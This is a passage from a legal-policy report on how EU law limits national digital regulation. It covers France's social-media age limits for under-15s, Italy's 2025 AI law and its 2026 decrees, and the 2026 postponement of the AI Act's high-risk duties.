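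The weakness of this approach is that the work starts again with each provider, even though they may all share a harmful feature. Its advantage is that the state must produce evidence about a particular service.

### Age checks on pornography sites

France has used the case-by-case route against pornography sites. A 2024 law requires them to check users' ages, and in February 2025 ministers extended the duty by order to 17 sites based in other member states.

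The Court of Justice ruled on age checks of this kind on 16 June 2026, in Case C-188/24, which two Czech companies had brought against earlier French rules. According to the CJEU's *Information society services* (2026), member states may require pornography sites to verify users' ages. The checks restrict the free movement of services, but protecting minors can justify them. The Star's *France can enforce porn site age checks, EU court says* (2026) reports that France can apply them to a provider in another member state if it first asks the home state to act and notifies both that state and the Commission, except in urgent cases.

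France could not simply extend its rules for pornography sites to social networks. Those rules rest on an EU directive on audiovisual media, which obliges member states to protect minors from harmful content and mentions age checks as a means. For social networks, the DSA still prevents France from imposing similar rules.

### A second French law

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how platforms should protect minors under Article 28 of the DSA. They recommend age verification where EU law, or national law that complies with it, sets a minimum age for a service, including "specifically defined categories of online social media services". France had pressed for this passage. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for digital affairs, said it let each country set a minimum age and compel platforms to check it.

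In September 2025 the Commission told national regulators that member states could set a minimum age as a matter of social policy but could not impose extra duties on platforms. Miller's bill, introduced that November, still began as a stricter version of the 2023 law, with fines of up to 3% of turnover.

The Conseil d'État, which advises on French bills and is also the country's highest administrative court, proposed a way round the problem in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026). It suggested that the law forbid under-15s to use social networks, instead of forbidding the networks to admit them. Their access would then be illegal under national law, and the DSA's enforcement mechanisms against illegal content would apply to the platforms.

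The Conseil d'État also warned that a blanket ban was disproportionate. It recommended banning outright only the services the government listed as dangerous and letting parents authorise the rest. Miller's committee rewrote the bill along these lines. A committee of the Sénat, the upper house, warned that a blanket ban could be unconstitutional and would bypass parents.

The Commission objected again on 6 July 2026, arguing that the bill would encroach on the DSA (Satellifacts, *Réseaux sociaux : Bruxelles appelle la France à revoir sa copie*, 2026). On 21 July parliament passed a flat ban for under-15s, to apply to new accounts from September. Lawmakers had removed the age-checking and enforcement provisions (Tanti, *France bans social media for under-15s*, 2026).

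| | Law of July 2023 | Miller's bill as introduced, November 2025 | Law passed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Social networks | Social networks | Children under 15 |
| Could a parent allow access? | Yes | No | No |
| Age checks | To a standard set by Arcom | To a standard set by Arcom | Not regulated |
| Maximum fine for networks | 1% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover | None |
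| Outcome | Never entered into force | Rewritten in committee | Ban struck down in August 2026 |

France's Constitutional Council struck down the ban on 14 August on French constitutional grounds, without ruling on EU law. According to its *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), the ban restricted freedom of expression too much because it covered services with no proven risk and left parents no say. It also required everyone, including adults, to prove their age, without any legal safeguards for their privacy.

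The blogger Authueil (2026), in *Nouvelle claque pour le législateur sur le numérique*, calls this a trap, since France's constitution requires parliament to regulate the age checks while the Commission argues that EU law forbids it to impose them on platforms. The point about privacy is a good one, but parliament may have had a way out. The Conseil d'État had suggested placing the controls in the operating systems of phones and computers, which would put no duty on platforms. The ban's other faults, its breadth and its disregard for parents, were parliament's choice.

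EU law did make the French law worse in one respect. The 2023 version let parents give permission and provided for a standard on age checks, written after consulting the data protection authority. The 2026 law did neither, and the Constitutional Council faulted it on both points. Parliament had dropped the rules on age checks under pressure from the Commission.

### Whether national pressure changed the EU's position

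In August 2023, September 2025 and July 2026, the Commission took much the same legal position, that individual member states may not impose their own age duties on platforms. Its policy on a common EU age limit, however, has changed a great deal.

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), it would bar children under 13 from social media and allow those aged 13 to 15 only limited accounts linked to a parent's. The Act would cap use at an hour a day and require platforms to check ages. AI companions and chatbots would be off by default for minors. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

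The best evidence of French influence is the passage on national age limits for social media in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Miller attributes the passage to a French initiative. She was defending a bill that relied on it, so she had an interest in this account. But the Conseil d'État also cites the wording, and the Commission had no obvious need to mention national age limits if it wanted to discourage them.

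French influence on the KIDS Act is harder to establish. *Macron asks Brussels for an under-15s social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 8 September, nine days before the proposal, that President Macron had written to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to ask for an EU-wide ban after the French law fell. But von der Leyen had promised an expert panel a year earlier, and when it reported in July 2026 she announced that she would propose limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU to propose limits on children's social media access*), so Macron's letter cannot explain the proposal.

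Pressure from several directions is a better explanation. By January 2026 Denmark, Italy, Spain and Greece were considering their own age limits, and the European Parliament had called for a limit of 16 in a non-binding vote. Australia had banned under-16s from the main platforms in December 2025. The proposal also goes further than the panel's recommendation of limited access with parental oversight for under-13s, according to SC Media's *EU proposes minimum age for unsupervised social media use* (2026). This suggests that politics mattered as well as expert advice, though it does not show which government made the difference.

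### Unprotected children or 27 sets of rules

Supporters of the French law can point to the harm that continued while it was not in force. Arcom found that 48% of teenagers regularly saw shocking content on social networks, including material on suicide and eating disorders. TikTok cut its French-speaking moderators from 687 to 509 between September 2023 and December 2024, while its monthly users in France grew by 3.7 million. Australia shows that one country can make global platforms act. Its regulator reported that they had closed 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s, although that figure does not measure how many children opened new ones.

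The French law would probably have achieved much less than Australia's. The judgment against Austria came five days before the last date the French law could have taken effect if Breton had approved it. From then on, any network based in Ireland could have argued that France, like Austria, had imposed a general duty on a whole category of services. The law would have been enforceable mainly against networks in France or outside the EU.

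France's existing age limit, 15 for data consent, has not worked well either. TikTok told French parliamentarians that it relies on a legal ground other than consent for younger users, and Miller concedes that the networks do not respect the rule in practice. National limits would also have differed, as the ages for data consent already do. Even with strict rules on paper in all 27 countries, children could have been little safer while the main companies answered to the authorities of only one or two.

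This is an argument for the ban on separate national regimes, but not for the EU's delay in writing a common rule. Article 28 of the DSA gave children some protection in the meantime, and the Commission can enforce it directly against the largest platforms. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, partly over the protection of minors. But Article 28 requires "appropriate and proportionate measures", which a company can dispute for years, whereas a fixed age is easy to check. This left a gap, because the duty was too vague to enforce quickly and member states could not make it more precise themselves.

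An expert quoted in *France's social media ban on under-15s 'likely ineffective'* (Jones, 2026) argues that a ban misses the root of the problem and calls for stronger EU rules on harmful design and the use of data. The KIDS Act would restrict endless scrolling and similar features for minors, which differing national age limits would not do.

France is nevertheless preparing another text, according to the Journal de l'Economie's *Réseaux sociaux pour les moins de 15 ans* (2026). If France notifies the new draft, the Commission could block it for twelve months because an EU proposal now covers the subject. The DSA took 38 months from proposal to general application, and at that pace the EU's KIDS Act would not apply until November 2029. A child who was ten when France passed its first law would then be at least 16, too old for the proposed limits.

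## Italy's artificial intelligence law

Italy passed a general law on artificial intelligence while France's age law was still waiting for approval. The Commission also objected to parts of this law, and the Italian Senate deleted or softened most of those parts. The law took effect on 10 October 2025, making Italy the first member state with a law of this kind.

### A bill older than the AI Act

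Italy's cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, according to *DdL Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) by the software industry association AssoSoftware. The government presented it to the Senate on 20 May, according to the parliamentary dossier *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati, 2025). The Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval the next day.

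The Italian bill had 26 articles, some stating general principles and others covering AI in hospitals, workplaces, public offices and courts. It named two government agencies as supervisors and made some harmful uses of AI a crime. It also authorised the government to settle many details later by legislative decree, a law that ministers write within limits set by parliament.

Italy notified the bill to the Commission on 2 August 2024, the day after the AI Act entered into force. Agrati (2025) explains in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva* that the bill contained two technical regulations, a preference for data centres in Italy and a duty to label AI-generated content. The Commission sent its detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, in early November, just as the three-month standstill was ending.

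Burelli (2025) estimates in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* that Italy had to wait until about December 2024. The wait caused no delay, because the Senate did not vote until 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed an amended text on 25 June by 136 votes to 94. The opposition Democratic Party voted against it. The title of the party's paper on the vote, *Ddl sull’intelligenza artificiale* (Deputati PD, 2025), lists objections about money, workers' protection and sensitive data, but not EU law. The Senate gave final approval on 17 September, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026).

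### What the Commission formally contested

Accounts differ on how much of the bill the opinion criticised. Burelli, an EU law scholar in Milan, relies on an annex to the record of the Chamber's sitting of 11 November 2024 and writes that the opinion concerned only the clause on data centres and the article on labels. The law firm newsletter DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* reports criticism "almost article by article". Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation*, another law firm's summary, also lists complaints about definitions, patients, professionals, courts, supervisors and penalties.

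Both accounts can be right, because one Commission letter can contain a detailed opinion and comments on the rest of a draft. A rule on what doctors tell patients governs doctors, not a product or an online service, so it would not normally draw a formal objection under the 2015 directive. Burelli gives the same explanation for the bill's definition of AI models, which she considered incompatible with the AI Act but not a technical regulation. The law firms do not distinguish detailed opinions from comments. The table below follows Burelli and counts everything outside the two notified provisions as a comment.

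| Subject | Notified bill, August 2024 | Law 132/2025 | Commission's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content | The letters "IA" at the start and end of a broadcast; video platforms must let uploaders flag AI content | Deleted | Formal objection |
| Data centres | Public buyers are to favour suppliers that keep "critical data" in Italy | Public buyers may favour suppliers that keep "strategic data" in Italy | Formal objection |
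| AI models | Italy's own definition, wider than the EU's | The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model | Comment |
| Patients | Right to know that AI is used, what its benefits are and how it reaches decisions | Right to know that AI is used | Comment |
| Professionals | May use AI only for supporting tasks | Use of AI must aim only at supporting tasks | Comment |
| Courts | AI only for organising work and for legal research | Judges keep every decision on law, facts and evidence | Comment |
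| Supervisors | Two government agencies | The same two agencies | Comment |

The distinction matters for the notification procedure but has little effect on whether a clause is lawful. A clause that conflicts with the AI Act is unenforceable even if the Commission raised the conflict only in a comment.

### The label that disappeared

The article on labels would have amended Italy's code on audiovisual media. A television channel that broadcast a deepfake of a minister giving a speech, for example, would have had to show the letters "IA" visibly at the start and end. For audio, it could have used a spoken announcement or suitable technology. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make their systems' output detectable as artificial and deployers to disclose deepfakes, but it does not prescribe an acronym or say where to put it.

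Burelli thought Italy should delete the label without delay because it went further than the AI Act. She also objected to the duty on video platforms because, even if it added nothing, it overlapped with duties the Act already imposed.

The second objection rests on the ban on converting regulations into national law, which goes back to *Variola*, a 1973 judgment that Agrati cites. People might mistake a national copy of a regulation for an ordinary Italian rule, which parliament could amend and Italian courts could interpret on their own. Member states may still adopt measures that help a regulation work, provided these do not hide its EU origin and stay within the discretion it leaves.

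The Senate removed the whole article, which Agrati calls its most significant change. The case shows how early the Commission thinks pre-emption begins. Article 50 was not due to apply until 2 August 2026, 21 months after the detailed opinion. The Commission therefore used an EU duty that did not yet bind anyone as an argument against a national one, as it had done with France's age law in 2023. No court ruled on the point, because Italy dropped the article.

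If the label had survived, Italian broadcasters would have had to use it almost ten months before the EU labelling duties were due to apply. The period without a labelling duty was short, and broadcasting and defamation rules still applied, but this is the clearest enforcement gap in the Italian law that the Commission's objection helped to create.

### Softer wording

The clause on data centres directed public authorities to steer their purchasing platforms towards AI suppliers that keep critical data in Italy. According to Hogan Lovells, the Commission wanted the term "critical data" limited to national security. The Senate replaced the term with "strategic data" and changed "are to be favoured" to "may be favoured".

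Agrati still sees an unjustified preference for Italian territory. Three amendments would have easily fixed this by treating data centres in other member states the same as those in Italy, but the Senate did not adopt them. A Dutch or French supplier that loses an Italian contract because its data centres are outside Italy would have a good argument in court.

Italy changed its definitions as the Commission asked. The government's May 2024 text, *ddl intelligenza artificiale* (2024), had its own definition of an AI system and a wider definition of a model than the EU's. The final law refers to the AI Act for both, with the odd result that it now defines "AI models" as general-purpose models only. A model that can only read X-rays is not an "AI model" in Italian law, though a product built on it is still an AI system. The Senate also tightened the opening article. The May 2024 text required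 courts to interpret the law in line with EU law in general, while Parlamento italiano's *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) names the AI Act.

The bill Italy notified to the Commission would have entitled patients to learn how AI could benefit their diagnosis or treatment and what logic it followed in reaching decisions. The Commission advised Italy to restrict the duty to disclosing the use of AI. The law now gives patients only the right to know that AI is in use, as the Italian doctors' federation FNOMCeO (2025) notes. Burelli argues that the GDPR already guarantees enough transparency when automated processing leads to delicate medical decisions. But the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic mainly concerns decisions made without a human. If a radiologist reads a scan with the help of software and then decides for herself, the patient may not have that right. The radiologist must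 still explain the diagnosis and the treatment under the ordinary rules on informed consent.

The rule for lawyers, accountants and other professionals hardly changed, although according to Hogan Lovells the Commission wanted Italy to remove limits on AI systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. The notified bill let these professionals use AI only for supporting tasks, and the law requires their use of it to be aimed only at supporting tasks. Agrati describes the new wording as more permissive, but both versions seem to allow the same uses.

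The notified bill allowed AI in court work "exclusively" for organisation, simplification and legal research, so a judge could not have used it to summarise witness statements. Burelli pointed out that the AI Act counts only some court uses as high-risk and does not let member states add their own restrictions. Under the final text, judges can use AI for more tasks, but they must interpret the law, weigh the evidence and decide the case themselves.

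### What survived

The final law kept the age rule. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI technologies and for the resulting data processing, while those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing themselves (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Neither Burelli nor Hogan Lovells reports any objection from the Commission, which had opposed a similar parental-consent rule in France. One likely reason is that Italy's clause does not tell companies how to check ages. This also makes the clause weak, because no one is clearly required to enforce it when a child under 14 opens a chatbot.

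The law also kept its criminal provisions, which punish people who deceive others by spreading AI-generated content and change the offences of market manipulation and plagiarism. Criminal law is largely a national power, so the Commission had less reason to object. It reminded Italy that Article 99 of the AI Act already covers penalties for breaking the Act, and asked the government to fit its future decrees to that article. Parliament kept the broad mandate to regulate unlawful uses of AI by decree, though Burelli had expected parliament to drop it. The government used the mandate the following year.

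Article 3(5) of Italy's law, in the version that the Chamber's committees approved (Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025)), prevents the law from imposing obligations beyond those in the AI Act. This protects companies from stricter Italian duties and gives the government an answer to objections from the Commission. It also makes some of the other articles hard to interpret. For example, a patient's right to know that a hospital uses AI arguably goes beyond the AI Act, so a hospital could cite Article 3(5) against it. A court would then have to decide whether the specific article or the general clause prevails.

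The Commission stressed that AI authorities must be independent, but the government did not change its choice of supervisors. The law names the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), both of which answer to the government. An amendment under discussion in November 2024 would have created a dedicated authority for AI and neurotechnology, but parliament kept the two agencies.

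In the government's favour, the AI Act requires authorities to use their powers independently, but does not generally require them to be as separate from the government as data protection authorities are. ACN's independence is still a practical concern, because the agency might have to investigate a ministry's own AI system. The Italian law also lets it sign cooperation agreements with private companies, some of which it may later have to inspect.

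### The decrees of 2026

On 10 June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two legislative decrees. Alfredo Mantovano, a senior member of the prime minister's office, said the decrees made Italy the first nation with comprehensive national rules on AI, according to Radiocor's *AI*. The first, finalised as Legislative Decree 160/2026, has applied since 30 September and covers policing, criminal law and civil liability.

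In civil cases, the decree presumes that a breach of the rules caused the damage, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Without such a presumption, a victim may have to show how a system that only the company can inspect caused the harm. The EU's AI Liability Directive would have contained a similar presumption, but its withdrawal left room for a national rule, which Italy introduced within 20 months.

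The same decree lets police identify people by their faces in real time if a judicial authority approves. The AI Act also leaves this matter to member states, but unlike most of the national rules in the earlier cases, this one permits something that would otherwise be banned. The Act prohibits the practice in public places except for a short list of purposes, and even then a national law must authorise it. Briotti (2026) reports in *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* that the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, promised it would not become a "Big Brother".

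The new criminal offences are the most ambitious part of the law. People who develop, modify or use high-risk AI without adequate safeguards can be imprisoned for up to ten years, according to Troccoli (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici*. The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so Italian prosecutors could have to argue about what counts as an adequate safeguard before those requirements apply. A developer would then have a strong objection, because the AI Act gives it more time to install the safeguards that Italy would punish it for lacking.

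Mantovano said the decrees came out of constant dialogue with the EU. But dialogue does not replace notification, so any new technical requirement in the decrees that Italy had not notified would be unenforceable, as Belgium's alarm tests were.

The other decree gives the supervisors their powers. The data protection authority delivered its opinion on the draft on 14 July (Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026)). Ministers gave final approval to a decree on 4 August, together with €100 million for training teachers (Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026)). Legislative Decree 179/2026 is dated 7 October, three days before parliament's mandate to the government expired.

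Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* describes how the decree divides oversight of AI. AgID oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, and ACN is the general market surveillance authority. The central bank and the regulators for securities and insurance supervise high-risk AI in finance. The data protection authority supervises AI used in biometrics, emotion recognition and the justice system. The decree partly answers the Commission's concern, because independent bodies now supervise some of the most sensitive uses.

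Italy was slow to set up enforcement of the AI Act, and the Commission's objections were not the cause. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since 2 February 2025, and member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Italy named its authorities in a law that took effect in October 2025, but the decree containing their inspection powers and the system of fines took effect only on 23 October 2026, almost 15 months after the EU deadline. In the meantime, the data protection authority could act against systems that misused personal data.

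### Whether Italy needed the law

Burelli concludes that the parts of the bill she examined would be superfluous even if they did not conflict with the AI Act, and that the bill's purpose was mainly political. She argues that its rules for hospitals and courts are not exempt from the Act just because they are sectoral, since the Act applies to AI in every sector except those it expressly excludes, such as defence. She concedes that the Act may not be a pure case of maximum harmonisation, and quotes a colleague, Inglese, who thinks the EU took a more pragmatic approach and left member states some room.

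Agrati, writing in July 2025 before the final vote, accepted that the Senate had dealt with most of the Commission's criticism but still thought infringement proceedings were possible. Her strongest argument is that a civil servant who finds an Italian law and an EU regulation on the same subject will tend to apply the Italian one, since it is shorter and more familiar. If the two conflict, nobody will notice until someone sues. She also warns that a national law passed before the Commission has issued its guidance on the AI Act may be out of date from the start.

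Others see the Italian law and the AI Act as having separate roles. Parliament's dossier describes the law as dealing with Italian conditions, matters the AI Act does not expressly cover, and matters it leaves to member states. *Le norme italiane sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), by the law firm Bird & Bird, similarly presents the bill as accompanying the AI Act without aiming to overlap with it.

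The decrees, which neither Burelli nor Agrati could take into account, strengthen the case for the law. Only national rules could give Italian authorities their powers, and a victim of faulty AI now has an easier claim in court. The critics are more convincing about the law's general principles and its rules for professionals, which add little and create doubt about which text to follow. Italy could have passed only the useful parts as a short implementing act. Hogan Lovells suggested in 2024 that withdrawing the bill would be the easiest way to avoid overlap, but that would also have delayed the supervisors, who were already late.

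### No duty for frontier models

None of the law's 28 article headings concerns the safety of the most capable AI models. The closest are a mandate to regulate the data and algorithms used to train AI, and an article on using AI to strengthen national cybersecurity. The offences in Decree 160 concern high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether they would apply to a company that releases only a general-purpose model.

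Italy's law does not require a developer whose model could find unknown flaws in Italian banks' software to do any testing or reporting beyond what the AI Act requires, and Article 3(5) makes it difficult to read such a duty into the law. Italy had not proposed a rule on frontier models, so the Commission had none to strike out. The AI Act's rules on these models were already law when the government notified its bill, and the government left the subject to the EU.

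## High-risk AI: national rules displaced, EU duties postponed

The Commission objected to Italy's labels for AI content long before the EU's own labelling duty was due to apply. High-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, raises the same problem over a longer period. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawyers disagree about how much of the subject the Act has taken over, and therefore about whether member states may regulate these systems in the meantime.

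### How much of the field the Act occupies

EU lawyers say a law "occupies the field" when it leaves no room for national rules on its subject. Suppose a member state wants landlords' rent-setting software to pass a fairness test before anyone uses it. A court would first check whether the AI Act covers the software. The Act excludes military and national security uses, scientific research and purely private use, but rent-setting software falls within its scope. The court would then ask whether the Act also governs testing before use, and whether any article lets member states add their own rules.

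The Act's testing requirements apply to uses on its high-risk list, which does not include setting rents, so it is hard to say whether the Act governs the testing of rent software. EU lawmakers may have left the matter to national parliaments, or they may have decided that rent software needed no test, in which case a national test would undo their decision.

The preamble favours the stricter reading, since it rules out national restrictions on AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) concludes that EU law now occupies the field on questions of AI safety. It cites the 1996 judgment in *Hedley Lomas*, in which Britain had refused to license exports of live sheep to Spain because it believed that Spanish slaughterhouses were ignoring an EU directive on stunning animals. The Court of Justice held the refusal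 unlawful, even though the directive contained no EU procedure for checking compliance. If the same logic holds for AI, poor enforcement of the Act in one country would not restore another country's power to regulate.

There are also good arguments for a narrower reading. The statement about national restrictions appears only in the preamble, whereas the EU's regulation on medical devices has a binding article that forbids member states to restrict compliant devices. The protocol on shared competence limits pre-emption to the elements that an EU act governs. The preamble to the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act also seems to imply that some national rules will survive, because it calls for authorities to avoid overlaps when they enforce "sectoral and national laws". This is weak evidence, though, because the phrase could refer to general laws on consumer protection or employment.

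The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. Until it does, a national parliament cannot know whether its AI law will stand.

### A wide scope and few duties

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, raised the problem within months of the Commission's proposal. They sorted the draft's rules into four levels of risk. The draft banned a few practices, set detailed requirements for high-risk systems and required openness about some others. For everything else, the Commission and member states would only "encourage" and "facilitate" voluntary codes of conduct.

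However, the draft covered all kinds of AI systems. If it fully harmonised the rules for all of them, member states could no longer regulate systems on which the EU had placed no duties. The rent software would then face neither an EU test nor a national one. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the Act could block legitimate national AI policy and urged legislators to prioritise this problem.

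Legislators made some concessions, including a power for member states to protect workers better, but they kept the Act's structure. Five years later, *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, in the Common Market Law Review, makes the same argument about the final text. It says the Act occupies nearly all the policy space for AI systems while imposing real obligations on only a fraction of them. On this view, the Act's main effect is to take power over AI away from member states, and it deregulates much more than it regulates. Without opposing harmonisation, the article argues that debating only the Act's detailed requirements misses its purpose, which was to stop national rules from splitting the market.

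The asymmetry is real, but the Act deregulates only where a member state had an AI-specific rule or would have adopted one. Many AI systems, such as spam filters and video game opponents, do not need rules of their own, and general law still applies to them. A tenancy law that caps rents, for example, also binds landlords who use software. Some of the Act's articles also expressly leave decisions to national law, as Italy's rules on facial recognition show.

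Other scholars deny that pre-emption is complete. Inglese, whom Burelli quotes in her criticism of the Italian bill, thinks the EU left member states some room. Gill-Pedro agrees about one group of rules but not another.

### Rules for sellers and rules for users

Gill-Pedro regards the Act as full harmonisation for providers, the companies that develop and sell AI systems. The single market is meant to prevent countries from imposing different requirements on these companies. He expects the Court to be strict even with national authorities that use the Act's own powers to order a system off the market. A company that has followed the EU procedure has a right to sell, so the authority would have to show that its order was necessary and proportionate.

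He takes a different view of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies, and a few private firms such as lenders and some insurers, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and how humans will oversee the system. The Commission did not propose this duty. The European Parliament added it for all users of high-risk AI, and negotiators narrowed it mostly to the public sector in the final talks.

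Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets a minimum. Nobody has to use an AI system, so a public body that may refuse one must also be free to examine it more thoroughly than Article 27 requires before accepting it. He compares this with Keck, a 1993 case about a French ban on reselling goods at a loss. The Court held that national rules on how goods are sold, unlike rules on the goods themselves, do not restrict trade as long as they affect domestic and imported goods equally.

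One of his examples is a local council considering an AI spam filter. The Act does not require an assessment, but the filter might discard messages from people who are suicidal or mentally ill. He sees nothing in the Act to stop the council from checking for this first. Nor would the Act stop a planning office from studying how its software treats businesses, although Article 27 mentions only natural persons.

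Gill-Pedro's argument works well for a public body's own decisions, but less well for a law that requires every private company to carry out an assessment. Such a law restricts what other people may do with a product, and the Act's preamble mentions restrictions on "use" as well as on marketing. He excludes complete bans and coordinated refusals that would divide the market. The Court has also become more suspicious of rules on use since Keck. In a case about Swedish limits on where people could ride jet skis, it accepted that such limits can hinder trade, because few people buy a machine they can hardly use, although a state may be able to justify them on environmental grounds.

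### What the EU postponed in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply. The regulation's official text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
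| Deadline for naming national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Openness about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale, otherwise unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
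| Ban on tools for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponed duties, which are the core of the Act, require providers to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Deployers' duties, including the assessment under Article 27, were also postponed. The Act will therefore have been in force for 40 months before its high-risk duties apply to hiring software, and 48 months before they apply to medical devices.

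The duties do not cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, selling a single unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore still sell it unchanged in 2035 without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. Exempting products already on sale is common in EU law, and few software companies leave a product unchanged for years. But the rule gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and lets them argue later about whether an update was "significant".

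The Act's bans and its duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reported that most of the transparency requirements also began to apply on schedule on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission started enforcing the Act.

The new ban took effect only this week. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks it by selling a tool made for this purpose, or if users can easily and repeatedly get such material from a general tool that lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break it only if they set out to make such material.

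A national parliament might want to go further than the ban does. According to the preamble, the ban does not cover realistic pictures of partial nudity that show no intimate parts, so an app that puts a classmate in a bikini falls outside it. A member state could still punish the person who makes or shares such a picture, because the regulation leaves national criminal law and the victim's right to sue in place. Whether the state could also ban the app depends on which reading of pre-emption is right.

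### Why the duties came late

The Act sets its requirements in general terms. For example, a provider must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until those that remain are "acceptable", but the Act does not specify how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject. Technical standards are supposed to answer such questions. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request, and if a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply. Without these standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires and risks a fine if it gets this wrong.

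The Commission drafted its first request for standards in December 2022, a year and a half before the Act became law, but the standards were not ready for August 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a survey of AI governance, reports repeated delays. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found slow progress on standards, official guidelines and national enforcement authorities. The 2026 regulation gives much the same reasons for the postponement and adds that, without this support, the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

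This is a reasonable argument for some delay, because a duty that nobody knows how to meet mostly produces paperwork. But the delay makes the date when a public law applies depend on private bodies in which, as scholars cited by Gill-Pedro point out, large companies have disproportionate influence. There is no evidence that companies slowed the work on purpose, but they had little reason to hurry if late standards would postpone their duties. The Commission could have written technical rules itself, known as common specifications, and the regulation lists their absence as one cause of the delay.

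Individual governments may have had reservations, but together they accepted the postponement. Their permanent representatives in Brussels confirmed the compromise with the Parliament on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The final text protects national interests mainly in supervision. The AI Office gained sole charge of many systems built on a company's own model, but national authorities remain responsible for AI in critical infrastructure, regulated products and courts, and for systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide. The regulation justifies these exceptions by the need for specialised supervision, but they also suited governments that wanted to keep their own supervisors in charge.

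None of the regulation's amendments lets a member state apply its own rules to high-risk AI while the EU duties are postponed.

### A national law on ranking job applicants

Suppose a member state drafts a law that sets four requirements for software that ranks job applicants and takes effect in June 2027. The Act classes such software as high-risk, so the Act's duties will apply to it from 2 December 2027.

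| Requirement in the draft law | If the Act occupies the whole field | If Gill-Pedro is right | If the Act displaces only what it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors must pass an independent bias audit before selling | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked from December 2027, arguable before |
| Private employers must assess the effects on applicants before using the software | Blocked | Unclear | Probably allowed |
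| Government agencies must examine their own recruitment software more closely than Article 27 requires | Doubtful | Allowed | Allowed |
| All employers must give rejected applicants reasons, whether or not they use AI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The vendor audit is the most vulnerable. The Act already sets requirements for data quality and accuracy, and it lets vendors of hiring software check their own compliance. A compulsory outside audit would be a stricter national requirement on providers, which even Gill-Pedro's view rules out.

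The government's best argument is that no EU duty to test hiring software will apply in June 2027, so the national audit would not contradict one. A temporary law that copied the coming EU duties would be easier to defend than an audit of the government's own design, as with any regulation that is in force but not yet applicable. The postponement weakens even this argument. In 2026 EU lawmakers reconsidered the date and deliberately gave vendors until December 2027. A national law that started six months earlier would take that time away, and it would have to work without the standards whose absence caused the delay.

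The exemption for older products gives the government another argument. The amended Act "shall apply" to older high-risk systems "only if" their design changes significantly. Read literally, the Act does not apply to an unchanged tool from 2026, so a member state could keep regulating that tool for as long as vendors sell it. A vendor would answer that the exemption was itself a decision by EU lawmakers. The preamble lets such systems stay on sale "without any additional obligations", although that phrase may refer only to obligations under the Act.

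Even if the law survived these arguments, it would face practical problems. The audit requirement is probably a technical regulation, so the government would have to notify the draft and wait at least three months. If vendors sell the software as an online service, the country-of-origin rule would protect those based in other member states, as it protected Google and Meta from Austria's platform law. The audit requirement might then bind only the country's own start-ups.

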